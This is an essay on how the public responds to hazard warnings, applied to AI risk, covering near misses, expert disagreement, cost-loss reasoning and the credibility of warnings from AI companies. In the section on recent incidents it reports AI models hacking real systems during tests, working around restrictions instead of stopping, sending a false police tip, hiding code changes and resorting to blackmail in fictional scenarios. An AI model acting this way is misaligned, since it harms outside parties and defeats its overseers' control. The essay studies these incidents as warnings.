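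Experience can sometimes help people judge risk. Weber gives the example of parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common vaccine, and decide against it. Doctors have the same statistic, but they also remember thousands of uneventful vaccinations, and they tend to advocate strongly for the vaccine. Because a frightening description of a rare event can have too much influence, it is understandable that people dismiss AI warnings when their own use has gone well. Judging from experience works for vaccines and many other things, but it works badly for AI hazards.

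Weber thinks climate change has the same problem. In 2006, few Americans had noticed serious harm from it where they lived, while climate scientists were watching the climate change in the Arctic. The scientists were also more used to trusting models and statistics. People who test AI models for a living are in a similar position to those scientists, because in tests they regularly see alarming behavior that most users never see.

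### False alarms and precautions that worked

People also have past experience of warnings. If repeated warnings aren't followed by disasters, people may stop listening, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

The hurricane evidence for a cry-wolf effect is weaker than the fable suggests. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that season. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who looked for a cry-wolf effect and didn't find one. The unnecessary evacuation for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

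Other evidence suggests the opposite. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* reports that residents who came through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California without much damage tended to assume that later threats would be mild too. The near-miss experiments would also predict some cry-wolf effect, since a hurricane that misses after an evacuation order is both a false alarm and a near miss.

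Perhaps people forgive a false alarm when they can see why it happened. Bertha was a real hurricane, and South Carolinians could see it hit their neighbours further up the coast. Hawaii's false missile alert came with no such visible event, which may be why people said they would trust a tsunami warning more. If this guess is right, people would be less forgiving of false alarms about AI. When an AI attack doesn't follow a warning, the public has nothing similar to look at and can't easily tell whether the threat went elsewhere or never existed.

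Successful precautions create a similar problem. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent enormous sums fixing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. They could easily conclude the same about the encryption warnings of December 2026, because nothing visible will happen if network operators replace the weak encryption in time. The near-miss research suggests that the people who issued the warnings could partly remedy this by explaining afterwards exactly what the repair prevented, with examples of systems that had been open to attack.

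### Simulations, demonstrations and talks

If people have no real experience of AI disasters, and nobody wants them to gain it, something else may have to take the place of that experience. Weber suggests evoking worry about climate change by simulating its concrete effects on places people live in or care about. A similar simulation for AI might show a town's residents a day when their own hospital, bank and water company stopped working.

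It's hard to know how well a simulation would work. Reinhardt, in *Imagining Worse than Reality*, compared people answering questions about hypothetical hurricanes with people who had been through real ones, and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical storms. A simulation may therefore cause a lot of alarm but give its designers little information about what people would do in a real emergency. People's past experience also affects how they respond to a simulation. Demuth and colleagues cite an experiment with a hypothetical hurricane in which past experience of hurricanes made people less fearful, and so less inclined to leave.

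Weber also warns that raising concern about one risk may reduce concern about others, and that worry may be necessary for action but not sufficient. The Miami results fit the second point, since distress raised people's fear but had no overall effect on their intention to leave. A simulation that ends with participants practising a response, such as disconnecting a system or finding another way to pay, would probably be more useful than one that ends with the disaster.

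AI developers already produce something like demonstrations of AI hazards. Anthropic has published case studies in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act for them. In earlier work, it put models in fictional scenarios where some resorted to blackmail. The company describes the case studies as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". They are mainly for developers and evaluators, who can use them to measure similar failures and build safeguards. Some members of the public who see a model blackmail a fictional executive may conclude that it could happen at their own company, while others may decide that researchers had to invent a strange situation to get the result, and treat it almost as if nothing had happened.

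Talking to people directly can change what they say they believe, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A 35-minute conversation followed, in which Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the study matched responses from 89 of them across identical surveys taken before and after the event.

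The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which was one step up among the seven ranges people could choose from. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Answers changed most among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

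The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, though the survey was anonymous. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether anyone still felt the same a week later or did anything about it.

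The newcomers arrived with much the same estimates as everyone else, so a lower starting point does not explain why their estimates moved more. An hour of argument may influence people who have never thought about the subject. But they will go back to using harmless chatbots the next morning, and if Weber is right that people give recent experience a lot of weight, the effect of the talk will probably fade.

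### Recent AI incidents as near misses

Several incidents in 2026 look like near misses. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, soon after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, and said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library that programmers download software from, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four test runs.

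People can easily see these events as disasters that did not occur. The Next Web stressed that no model had decided to break out, and that the models were running without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or worked with other agents. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Someone who reads only this could reasonably conclude that a testing firm made a configuration mistake and has now fixed it.

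But Anthropic's investigation also supports the other interpretation. Its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. So a correctly labelled test might not have prevented the attack. The near-miss experiments suggest that people who hear about the misconfiguration and people who hear about the edited transcript will have quite different levels of caution, even though both groups are hearing about the same incidents.

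In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

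Spam filtering seems to have worked as a safeguard in this case, but luck may also have helped prevent harm. If a detective had believed the tip, the police could have spent two months investigating an innocent person before Anthropic knew there was a problem to report to them. Anthropic seems to have taken the possibility of worse outcomes seriously, since it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The people closest to a near miss can evidently treat it as a warning even when it does little damage.

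AI developers have to notice a near miss before they can learn from it, and people in other industries find this difficult. In a survey of 349 hospital nurses for *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33% correctly recognised a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported one. Nurses are present when a patient almost gets the wrong drug, whereas Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find the models that had reached the internet.

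It is much harder to say how the public has interpreted the incidents. Headlines may have alarmed some people, while others will have noticed only that a company found a problem and nobody got hurt. To find out, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after an incident, as de Wolf and colleagues did during and after Dorian. Preferably, they would also ask what people had heard about the incident's cause.

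### Would a small disaster prompt action?

Some people hope that a limited AI disaster will frighten governments into preparing for a bigger one. There are precedents. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) point out in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* that the United States changed many of its security policies after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its emergency management and shelter policies after Hurricane Katrina. Weber's account of rare events also predicts a burst of concern when one happens. An AI accident might have a big effect even with few victims, as Three Mile Island did.

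A small AI disaster might not prompt people to act. The two American disasters that changed policy were among the worst in the country's recent history, and the harm was obvious to the public. A small AI disaster, by contrast, might look like an ordinary computer failure for days or weeks. By the time investigators had established that an AI system was responsible, attention might have moved on, because people give more weight to recent events, so their concern rises quickly after a disaster and then fades. Officials could also decide that existing protections were adequate. If an AI-run attack shut down three hospitals and staff restored them within a day, one minister might see a narrow escape while another took the recovery as proof that the emergency plan works.

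People are probably more likely to take the more worried view of an incident if it causes visible harm. Dillon writes that a near miss that causes no harm can make a hazard seem less threatening, while actual harm makes people feel vulnerable. An incident with identifiable victims would therefore probably prompt more action than the false police tip did, even if the model behaved no worse.

An AI emergency might not prompt the right action. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists how to learn the right lessons from such an emergency among the questions that still need work. Governments usually find it easiest to prevent a repeat of the last disaster. After an AI-run attack on hospitals, they would probably tighten hospital security, which would be sensible but would do little about AI-assisted biological weapons or a system acting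 outside human control.

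## Warnings when experts disagree

People who can't see a hazard and have never lived through one have to rely on experts. This is difficult with AI, because some highly qualified people think it could kill everyone and others think such fears are far-fetched.

"Experts disagree" can describe several situations. Volcanologists may be uncertain whether a volcano will erupt but agree that the chance is between 10% and 40%. If one says 1% and another says 50%, the public has to decide whom to believe, though they may all still advise people to leave the valley. Cybersecurity experts likewise recommended a quick switch after the encryption warnings of December 2026, despite their doubts about the threat.

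### How people react to uncertainty and conflict

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. In each experiment, some people read a message about science that mentioned uncertainty, and others read a version that didn't. Gustafson and Rice sorted the uncertainty into four types:

- Gaps in knowledge, as in "much remains unknown".
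- Numerical uncertainty, such as a range of 7 to 15 cm or a 65% chance.
- The general possibility that later research will change what scientists think.
- Disagreement among experts, or evidence that conflicts.

Disagreement was the only type of uncertainty that often made people believe the message less, trust its source less or be less willing to follow its advice. Seventeen of the 48 publications reported such an effect. Gustafson and Rice say that disagreement never had a positive effect, but their table lists one experiment, on electromagnetic fields, in which it improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. Numerical ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none. In one set of five experiments, vague verbal expressions of uncertainty slightly reduced trust, but numerical ones did not.

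The evidence that disagreement does harm is weaker than the count of 17 publications suggests. In seven of them, the only negative effect was that people thought scientists were less sure, or felt less sure themselves. People who read that scientists disagree and conclude that scientists are less sure have understood the message. Many of the experiments also used small samples of students. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested all four types of uncertainty on a national sample of 2,247 Americans. Disagreement did some harm to messages about climate change but none to messages about genetically modified food or dangerous machinery.

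Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, estimated the size of the effects from 71 studies with 62,895 participants. They grouped gaps in knowledge and the general tentativeness of science as one type of uncertainty. The table gives their average effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

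| Effect on | Disagreement (95% interval) | Gaps and tentativeness | Numerical uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the science seems | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.56) | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Credibility | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Attitudes | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.00) | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Intention to act | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.00) | −0.07 | 0.04 |

People clearly notice disagreement, but it doesn't change their attitudes much. The effect on attitudes is −0.12, which means the average person who read about a disagreement would rank about 45th from the bottom among 100 people who had not. The negative effect of numbers on attitudes comes from only three studies, so it is not a strong reason to avoid using numbers. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on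 trust across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results.

People can react very differently to a message even when its average effect is small. In one experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, reading that scientists disagreed about the safety of vaccines made supporters of vaccination more supportive and opponents more opposed. Disagreement about AI could easily have a similar effect, giving people who already dislike AI a reason to worry and enthusiasts a reason to relax.

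These experiments mostly measured what people thought after reading a short text about vaccines, food or the climate. None of the participants had to decide whether to leave home that night, so evidence about such decisions has to come from real crises, which are much messier.

### La Soufrière, 1976

In 1976 scientists argued in public about whether La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, was about to erupt catastrophically, and about 70,000 people spent months away from home. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the crisis in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, and their *Timeline of the volcanic crisis from July 1975* records what the scientists told officials and what officials did.

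The first explosion came on 8 July and darkened the sky for 20 minutes. The head of the local observatory, Michel Feuillard, saw no immediate danger, and officials gave no order to leave, but 25,000 people fled. Nearly all were back within two weeks. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris research institute, arrived on 13 July and was also reassuring. He thought no magma was involved and that a major eruption would give advance signs, but other scientists disagreed. Tazieff left for Ecuador on 26 July.

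In August the earthquakes multiplied, and scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would mean new magma was close to the surface. John Tomblin, a visiting expert from Trinidad, put the chance that magma was present at 25% and, if it was, the chance of a large eruption at 50%, for a combined chance of 12.5%. On 15 August Tomblin, Feuillard and Robert Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee, jointly told officials that they had to evacuate the area. The evacuation order covered 73,600 people, some of whom had left in the previous three days. By nine that evening all but about 2,000 had gone.

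The high compliance is weak evidence that people will evacuate while experts are publicly contesting a warning. The best-known sceptic was in Ecuador when residents left, and the three scientists who went to the officials gave the same advice. Residents could also feel earthquakes and see ash falling, and they had an official order, which is one of the best predictors of evacuation in hurricanes.

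The quarrel was worst after the evacuation. Tazieff returned on 29 August and contradicted Brousse. The next day an explosion injured him at the summit, and the day after that he said people could safely go back to work in the daytime. In November he argued on French television with Claude Allègre, the director of the Paris institute. The prefect, the French government's representative on the island, had meanwhile put the probability that nothing would happen at one in 10,000.

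No major eruption followed, and the volcano's 26 explosions over nine months killed nobody. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) explains that the report of fresh glass was a mistake. The evacuation lasted four to six months and cost an estimated 60% of Guadeloupe's annual GDP, not counting uninsured belongings or livestock.

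*Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States* (Komorowski, Morin and colleagues, 2017) reports that some islanders still think the evacuation was unnecessary, and that many believe it served a government policy of moving the banana port to another city. The experts' quarrel probably contributed to this distrust, but so did the cost, the false alarm and long-standing resentment of rule from Paris, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. Komorowski, Morin and colleagues doubt that better information would have made people much more willing to accept the decisions.

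Hincks and colleagues later estimated what the evidence from 1976 supported. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links possible causes, such as rising magma, to observations, such as earthquakes, with a probability for each link supplied by experts. For 31 August, the network gave a chance of about 40% for a magmatic eruption and 50% for no eruption at all. The experts already knew how the crisis had ended, which may have influenced their figures. But if the figures are roughly right, both the reassuring scientists and the alarmed ones had been too confident. They could have jointly told the public that they didn't know, and the experiments suggest that people react better to that than to experts openly disagreeing.

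Komorowski, Morin and colleagues say that officials demanded one clear answer from the scientists. That makes conflict worse, because a scientist who thinks there is a 40% chance of an eruption has to answer yes or no. Volcanologists have since tried to fix the problem with guidelines from the IAVCEI Subcommittee for Crisis Protocols, a committee of their international association. *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* covers what happens when differences in interpretation "erupt into public controversy". Settling differences in private first is feasible for a volcano with one observatory, but thousands of people can claim expertise on AI, and no committee could get them to do it.

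### The New Madrid prediction, 1990

Qualified scientists were divided in Guadeloupe, but nearly all qualified scientists agreed with each other in the central United States in 1990, and their agreement made surprisingly little difference.

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days, because he expected unusually strong tidal forces. Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) describe what followed in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*. Practically all earthquake seismologists rejected the prediction. But Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake insurance to their policies, a Red Cross chapter in the St. Louis area almost ran out of its 230,000 preparedness guides, and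 the National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas held earthquake drills. School closures kept up to 40,000 Missouri students at home on 3 December. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more happened anywhere in the world between 25 November and 10 December.

According to Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"*, newspapers kept repeating Browning's earthquake prediction even as they quoted experts who called it bunk. The public reacted, and newspapers then covered the reaction. Browning also had a supporter who looked qualified. An advertisement for his videotaped interview quoted David Stewart, of a university earthquake centre in Missouri, who called Browning perhaps "the most intelligent person I've ever met". Newspaper readers who saw one earthquake expert on each side might well have thought that experts were evenly split.

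Browning's prediction also named a place and a date, which the seismologists couldn't match. They could say that 3 December was no more dangerous than any other day, but they couldn't promise that nothing would happen, because the region has a real earthquake risk and had several major earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. The date seems to have mattered a lot, since State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards, although the long-run danger was the same. People who tend to wait when a warning gives no deadline were evidently willing to spend money when this one did.

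These figures don't show what share of residents believed Browning. Some may have thought he was probably wrong and bought insurance anyway, and officials, not parents, closed the schools. The episode is good evidence that a specific warning can prompt action even when experts reject it. AI experts, however, disagree with one another, whereas the experts in this case were united against an outsider, so the episode is a poor guide to their situation. Still, if someone with an impressive manner announced that an AI system would shut down the banks on a particular Monday, people might withdraw cash even if computer scientists called the claim nonsense.

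### Where AI experts disagree

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median probability of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. A warning that quoted only the median would hide how many researchers think the risk is much higher or close to zero. The survey predates most of the recent progress in AI, so opinions may have changed.

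The gap is even bigger between people chosen because they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's median of 0.12%.

The disagreement over AI is mostly not about values, according to Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) in *Why They Disagree*. They analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, and find where the two were incompatible. In 82% of the pairs on existential risk, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions.

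The table covers what Koçak and colleagues call root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. The examples come from their comparison of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligent AI. If every kind of premise were equally contentious, the last two columns would match.

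| Type of disagreement | Example | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Could many good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Will capabilities grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | Does the history of countermeasures apply to a disaster with no second chance? | 19.0% | 38.6% |
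| Values | None: both think human extinction would be unacceptable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people who talk for hours about technology may say less about their values than about how things work, though the models did try to recover unstated premises. Two human reviewers approved 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check did not cover the later step of deciding where the arguments clash. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain. The general finding is more believable because Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reached a similar one by having people argue with each other directly.

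If the disagreement is mainly about causes and forecasts, evidence could in principle reduce it, but progress may be slow. Koçak and colleagues note that opposing experts converged little after months of structured discussion.

The dispute about how gradually AI will improve closely resembles the one in Guadeloupe. In *What is to be forecast* (1979), Tazieff argued that an eruption reaches its violent climax as it develops, not at the start, so experienced volcanologists can watch it and judge where it is going. The scientists who favoured evacuation were thinking of the catastrophic 1902 eruption of Montagne Pelée on Martinique, in which they believed the worst came at or near the start. Both disputes depend largely on whether a clear sign of danger will appear while people still have time to act.

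### Telling the public how far experts agree

Warnings could tell people what experts do agree on. The closest tests of this approach were on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, not AI. Across 43 experiments, a single message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12.

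The same approach may not work for AI, because experts don't agree on how large the danger is. Claiming that they do would be false, and people who found out would have good reason to distrust the next message. Even where experts do agree, saying so can reduce support among some people. Gustafson and Rice describe experiments in which participants read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher percentages increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion. That suspicion would be more natural with AI experts, since many of them work for AI companies.

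Experts agree more on some narrower questions. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is a fairly weak statement, since someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could agree with it. But a warning could truthfully report this agreement alongside the wide range of probabilities that experts give.

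Agreement about what to do would be even more useful. According to the National Academies, effective warnings explain that experts agree on the protective action even though the physical details of the hazard are changing. A family deciding whether to leave doesn't need to know which volcanologist is right about the magma if they would all advise leaving. In Guadeloupe, this kind of agreement should have been possible for part of the area. Komorowski, Morin and colleagues argue that people closest to the volcano and downwind of it had to leave because of the gas and falling ash, whichever scientist was right about the eruption.

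### Precautions that both sides can support

The cost-loss rule can identify precautions that people should support even when their estimates of a risk differ widely. Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss of L that would otherwise happen with probability p. The expected loss without the precaution is p × L, so the precaution is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, which means that p is greater than C ÷ L.

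Suppose one group of experts puts the probability of an AI disaster at 1% and another puts it at 20%, and the disaster would cause a loss of 200 units. The first group's expected loss is 1% of 200, or 2 units, and the second group's is 40. Both groups should support a precaution that costs less than 2 units and oppose one that costs more than 40. They will disagree about precautions that cost between 2 and 40 units.

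This may be part of why Missourians bought earthquake insurance. A homeowner who thought there was a 5% chance that Browning knew what he was talking about, and a 50% chance of an earthquake if he did, would put the risk at 2.5%, which could easily justify a modest premium. Similarly, a hospital administrator who thinks AI-run cyberattacks are mostly hype could still agree to practise working without the network for a day, especially since ordinary faults also take networks down.

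The rule is harder to apply to very expensive precautions. Tomblin estimated the chance of an eruption at 12.5%, which made evacuating worthwhile if the eruption would have been more than eight times as bad as the evacuation. At 1%, it would have had to be more than 100 times as bad. French officials avoided the comparison because the president had asked for a "zero risk" policy when he visited the island in May. Taken literally, such a policy ignores the cost of precautions, and Guadeloupe's economy suffered as a result.

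The main objection to using this rule for AI is that the two groups disagree about the size of the loss as well as its probability. If LeCun is right that other AI systems would make a failure recoverable, the loss might be 50 instead of 200. A sceptic who puts the chance of failure at 1% then expects a loss of 0.5, and should reject even the precaution that costs 1.

They may also disagree about whether the precaution would work. If e is the chance that it works, the expected benefit is p × e × L. Someone who accepts a loss of 200 and a probability of 1%, but thinks the precaution has a one-in-four chance of working, expects a benefit of 0.5 for a cost of 1. Disagreement about response efficacy can therefore undo the agreement completely. They may disagree about the cost too, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases will put a high cost on delaying it.

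The probabilities of 1% and 20% are also fairly favourable to the argument. The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave 0.12%, which is below the 0.5% threshold for even the cheap precaution. They should support that precaution only if the loss is more than about 830 times the cost. Human extinction would surely exceed that ratio for most precautions. But if we treat the loss as practically infinite, the rule justifies almost any precaution against almost any imaginable danger, which sceptics have good reason to reject.

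The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose someone believes the 20% figure and is considering the precaution that costs 10. They also think that if the danger is real, there is a 90% chance of a clear sign early enough to take the precaution then. Their expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200), or 5.8, which is less than the 10 it would cost to act now. If they thought the chance of a timely sign was only 50%, the expected loss from waiting would be 21 and they should act immediately. Waiting is the better choice only if that chance is above about 79%. Two people can therefore agree about the danger, the loss and the precaution, but disagree about whether to take it today because they differ on how likely a timely sign is.

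When experts disagree about a hazard, it is worth asking both sides what they would count as a sign of it, and how long the precaution would take once they saw that sign. For example, an expert who wants to wait for clear evidence that AI systems can evade human control should be able to say in advance what that evidence would be. If the precaution takes two years to put in place, a sign that appears six months before the disaster comes too late.

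## Warnings from the companies that create the risk

The people most likely to see an early sign of danger from AI work for the companies that build it. They may know about a dangerous ability months before anyone else. But unlike a weather service, which gains nothing from a hurricane, an AI company can gain or lose a lot of money from a warning about its own products.

A company that warns about its own AI can lose because the warning may bring regulation, put off customers or be quoted in a lawsuit against it. It can gain because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. It may also gain from regulation if it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the gains outweigh the losses, and people inside the company may not know either.

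Bad news from an AI company is harder to interpret than bad news from the companies behind older hazards, which mostly had a simpler incentive. The utility that owned Three Mile Island, for example, had an obvious reason to play the accident down, so people could doubt its reassurances and believe any bad news it admitted.

### How people judge a source

In Lindell and Perry's model, people judge other parties' expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility for protection. Lindell and Perry take these three judgments from a theory of power by the psychologists French and Raven. A government can sometimes get people to act through rewards and punishments, but only if someone keeps checking whether they comply, which is rarely feasible. Otherwise it has to rely on people's belief that it understands the hazard, is on their side, and has a legitimate role in telling them what to do. Trustworthiness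 in this model includes being fair, unbiased, accurate and willing to tell the whole story.

Studies have found that people who rate these parties more highly on the three characteristics are more likely to prepare for a hazard. For AI companies, the three ratings could easily differ. A developer knows more about its own model than anyone else, so it should score well on expertise. It also has a financial reason to distort the truth, which makes it less trustworthy. And many people will think whoever built a dangerous system is responsible for making it safe.

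That last belief could make a warning less effective even if everyone believes the warning. As with earthquakes, people prepare more for tornadoes when they think protection is their own responsibility. Nobody causes a tornado, so people can fairly easily accept that arranging shelter is up to them. A hospital administrator who hears from an AI company that AI-run attacks are coming may reasonably ask why the company doesn't prevent them.

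### Arguing against one's own interest

A speaker's motives affect how persuasive they are. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. People seem to reason that a criminal would say this only if it were true.

Wendy Wood's *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978) describes a more elaborate experiment that she ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Participants learned that he used to work with either industrial or environmental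 interests, and that his audience was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

The speech was less persuasive when participants would have expected it from the speaker's background or audience. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, which Wood calls a reporting bias. When he had an environmentalist background, they thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, which she calls a knowledge bias.

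Critics can accuse AI companies of two kinds of bias. If a company exaggerates a danger to win favourable rules, that is a reporting bias. The other kind can affect people who are sincere. Many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they were already worried about AI, and they work with colleagues who are worried too. A listener may believe they are sincere and still think they are wrong. Removing the company's financial gain would not resolve this doubt.

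Wood notes that earlier experiments did not always find an advantage in speaking against one's interest, perhaps because researchers often failed to check what the audience expected the speaker to say. Other experiments have found that people who speak against their interest are more persuasive than biased speakers but no more persuasive than neutral ones, so an AI company that warns at its own expense may at best be as persuasive as an academic. Wood also expected the advantage to disappear when the speaker's position was very far from the listener's, because the listener would then look for an explanation other than the truth. This could happen when someone who uses a chatbot for recipes hears that AI could kill everyone.

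### How much should an interested source change a belief?

A listener who discounts a company's warning because of its motives may be reasoning well. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. They hear a warning from a disinterested source, which warns 90% of the time when a danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not. Out of 1,000 possible dangers like this one, 100 would be real, and the source would warn about 90 of them. It would also warn about 90 of the 900 that are not real. Half of its warnings would be correct, so the listener's belief should rise from 10% to 50%.

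Suppose instead that the source gains from warnings, so it warns 60% of the time even when there is no danger. It would still warn of 90 real dangers, but it would also give 540 false warnings. Only 90 of its 630 warnings would be correct, so the listener's belief in the danger should rise to just 14%. The table also includes a source that loses from warnings and therefore rarely gives them.

| Source | Warns when danger is real | Warns when it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
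| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinterested | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Loses from warning | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |

The source that is harmed by giving warnings fails to warn about most real dangers, but when it does warn, people should take it more seriously than they would a disinterested source. When it doesn't warn, they should be only slightly reassured.

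People don't know which row applies to an AI company, so a single warning can make a reasonable person somewhat more worried about the danger and much more cynical about the company. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be disinterested or to gain from warnings. After one warning, they should raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 22%. They should also raise their estimate of the probability that the company gains from warnings from 50% to 78%, because companies that gain from warnings issue more of them.

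A company could reduce this problem by publishing measurements. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) distinguish a source's expertise, which is how closely its reports track the truth, from its bias, which is how far they tend to err in one direction. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its owner can subtract two. A listener who knows roughly how much a company tends to exaggerate can adjust its numbers in the same way, but can't adjust a bare statement that a model is dangerous.

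Few people will do this arithmetic, and how much they think about the source may depend on their stake in the topic. *The Bi-directional Relationship* (Collins, 2018) describes a classic experiment in which a message's persuasiveness depended on the source's reliability when the topic had little personal relevance, and on the strength of the arguments when the topic was highly relevant. The general public may therefore react mainly to the company's name, while a bank's head of security may read the technical details.

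### A petrochemical town and a derailed train

Chemical companies have long operated near the people they endanger, and researchers have studied what those people do. In *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness*, Heath, Lee and colleagues (2018) examined what predicts whether people intend to shelter in place, which means going indoors and staying there until the danger passes. They used telephone surveys of 400 residents in each of four years (1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012), in a community with a high risk of chemical releases from petrochemical plants.

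Residents' views of the protective action predicted their intention to shelter, as did stakeholder norms, the study's version of the PADM's perceptions of other parties. How threatening they thought a release would be did not predict it. Their intention was also related to their opinion of Wally Wise Guy, a cartoon character who advocates sheltering. On the City of Pasadena, Texas's page *During an Emergency*, Wally is a turtle who says he always has his shelter with him and tells schoolchildren to go inside when the siren sounds.

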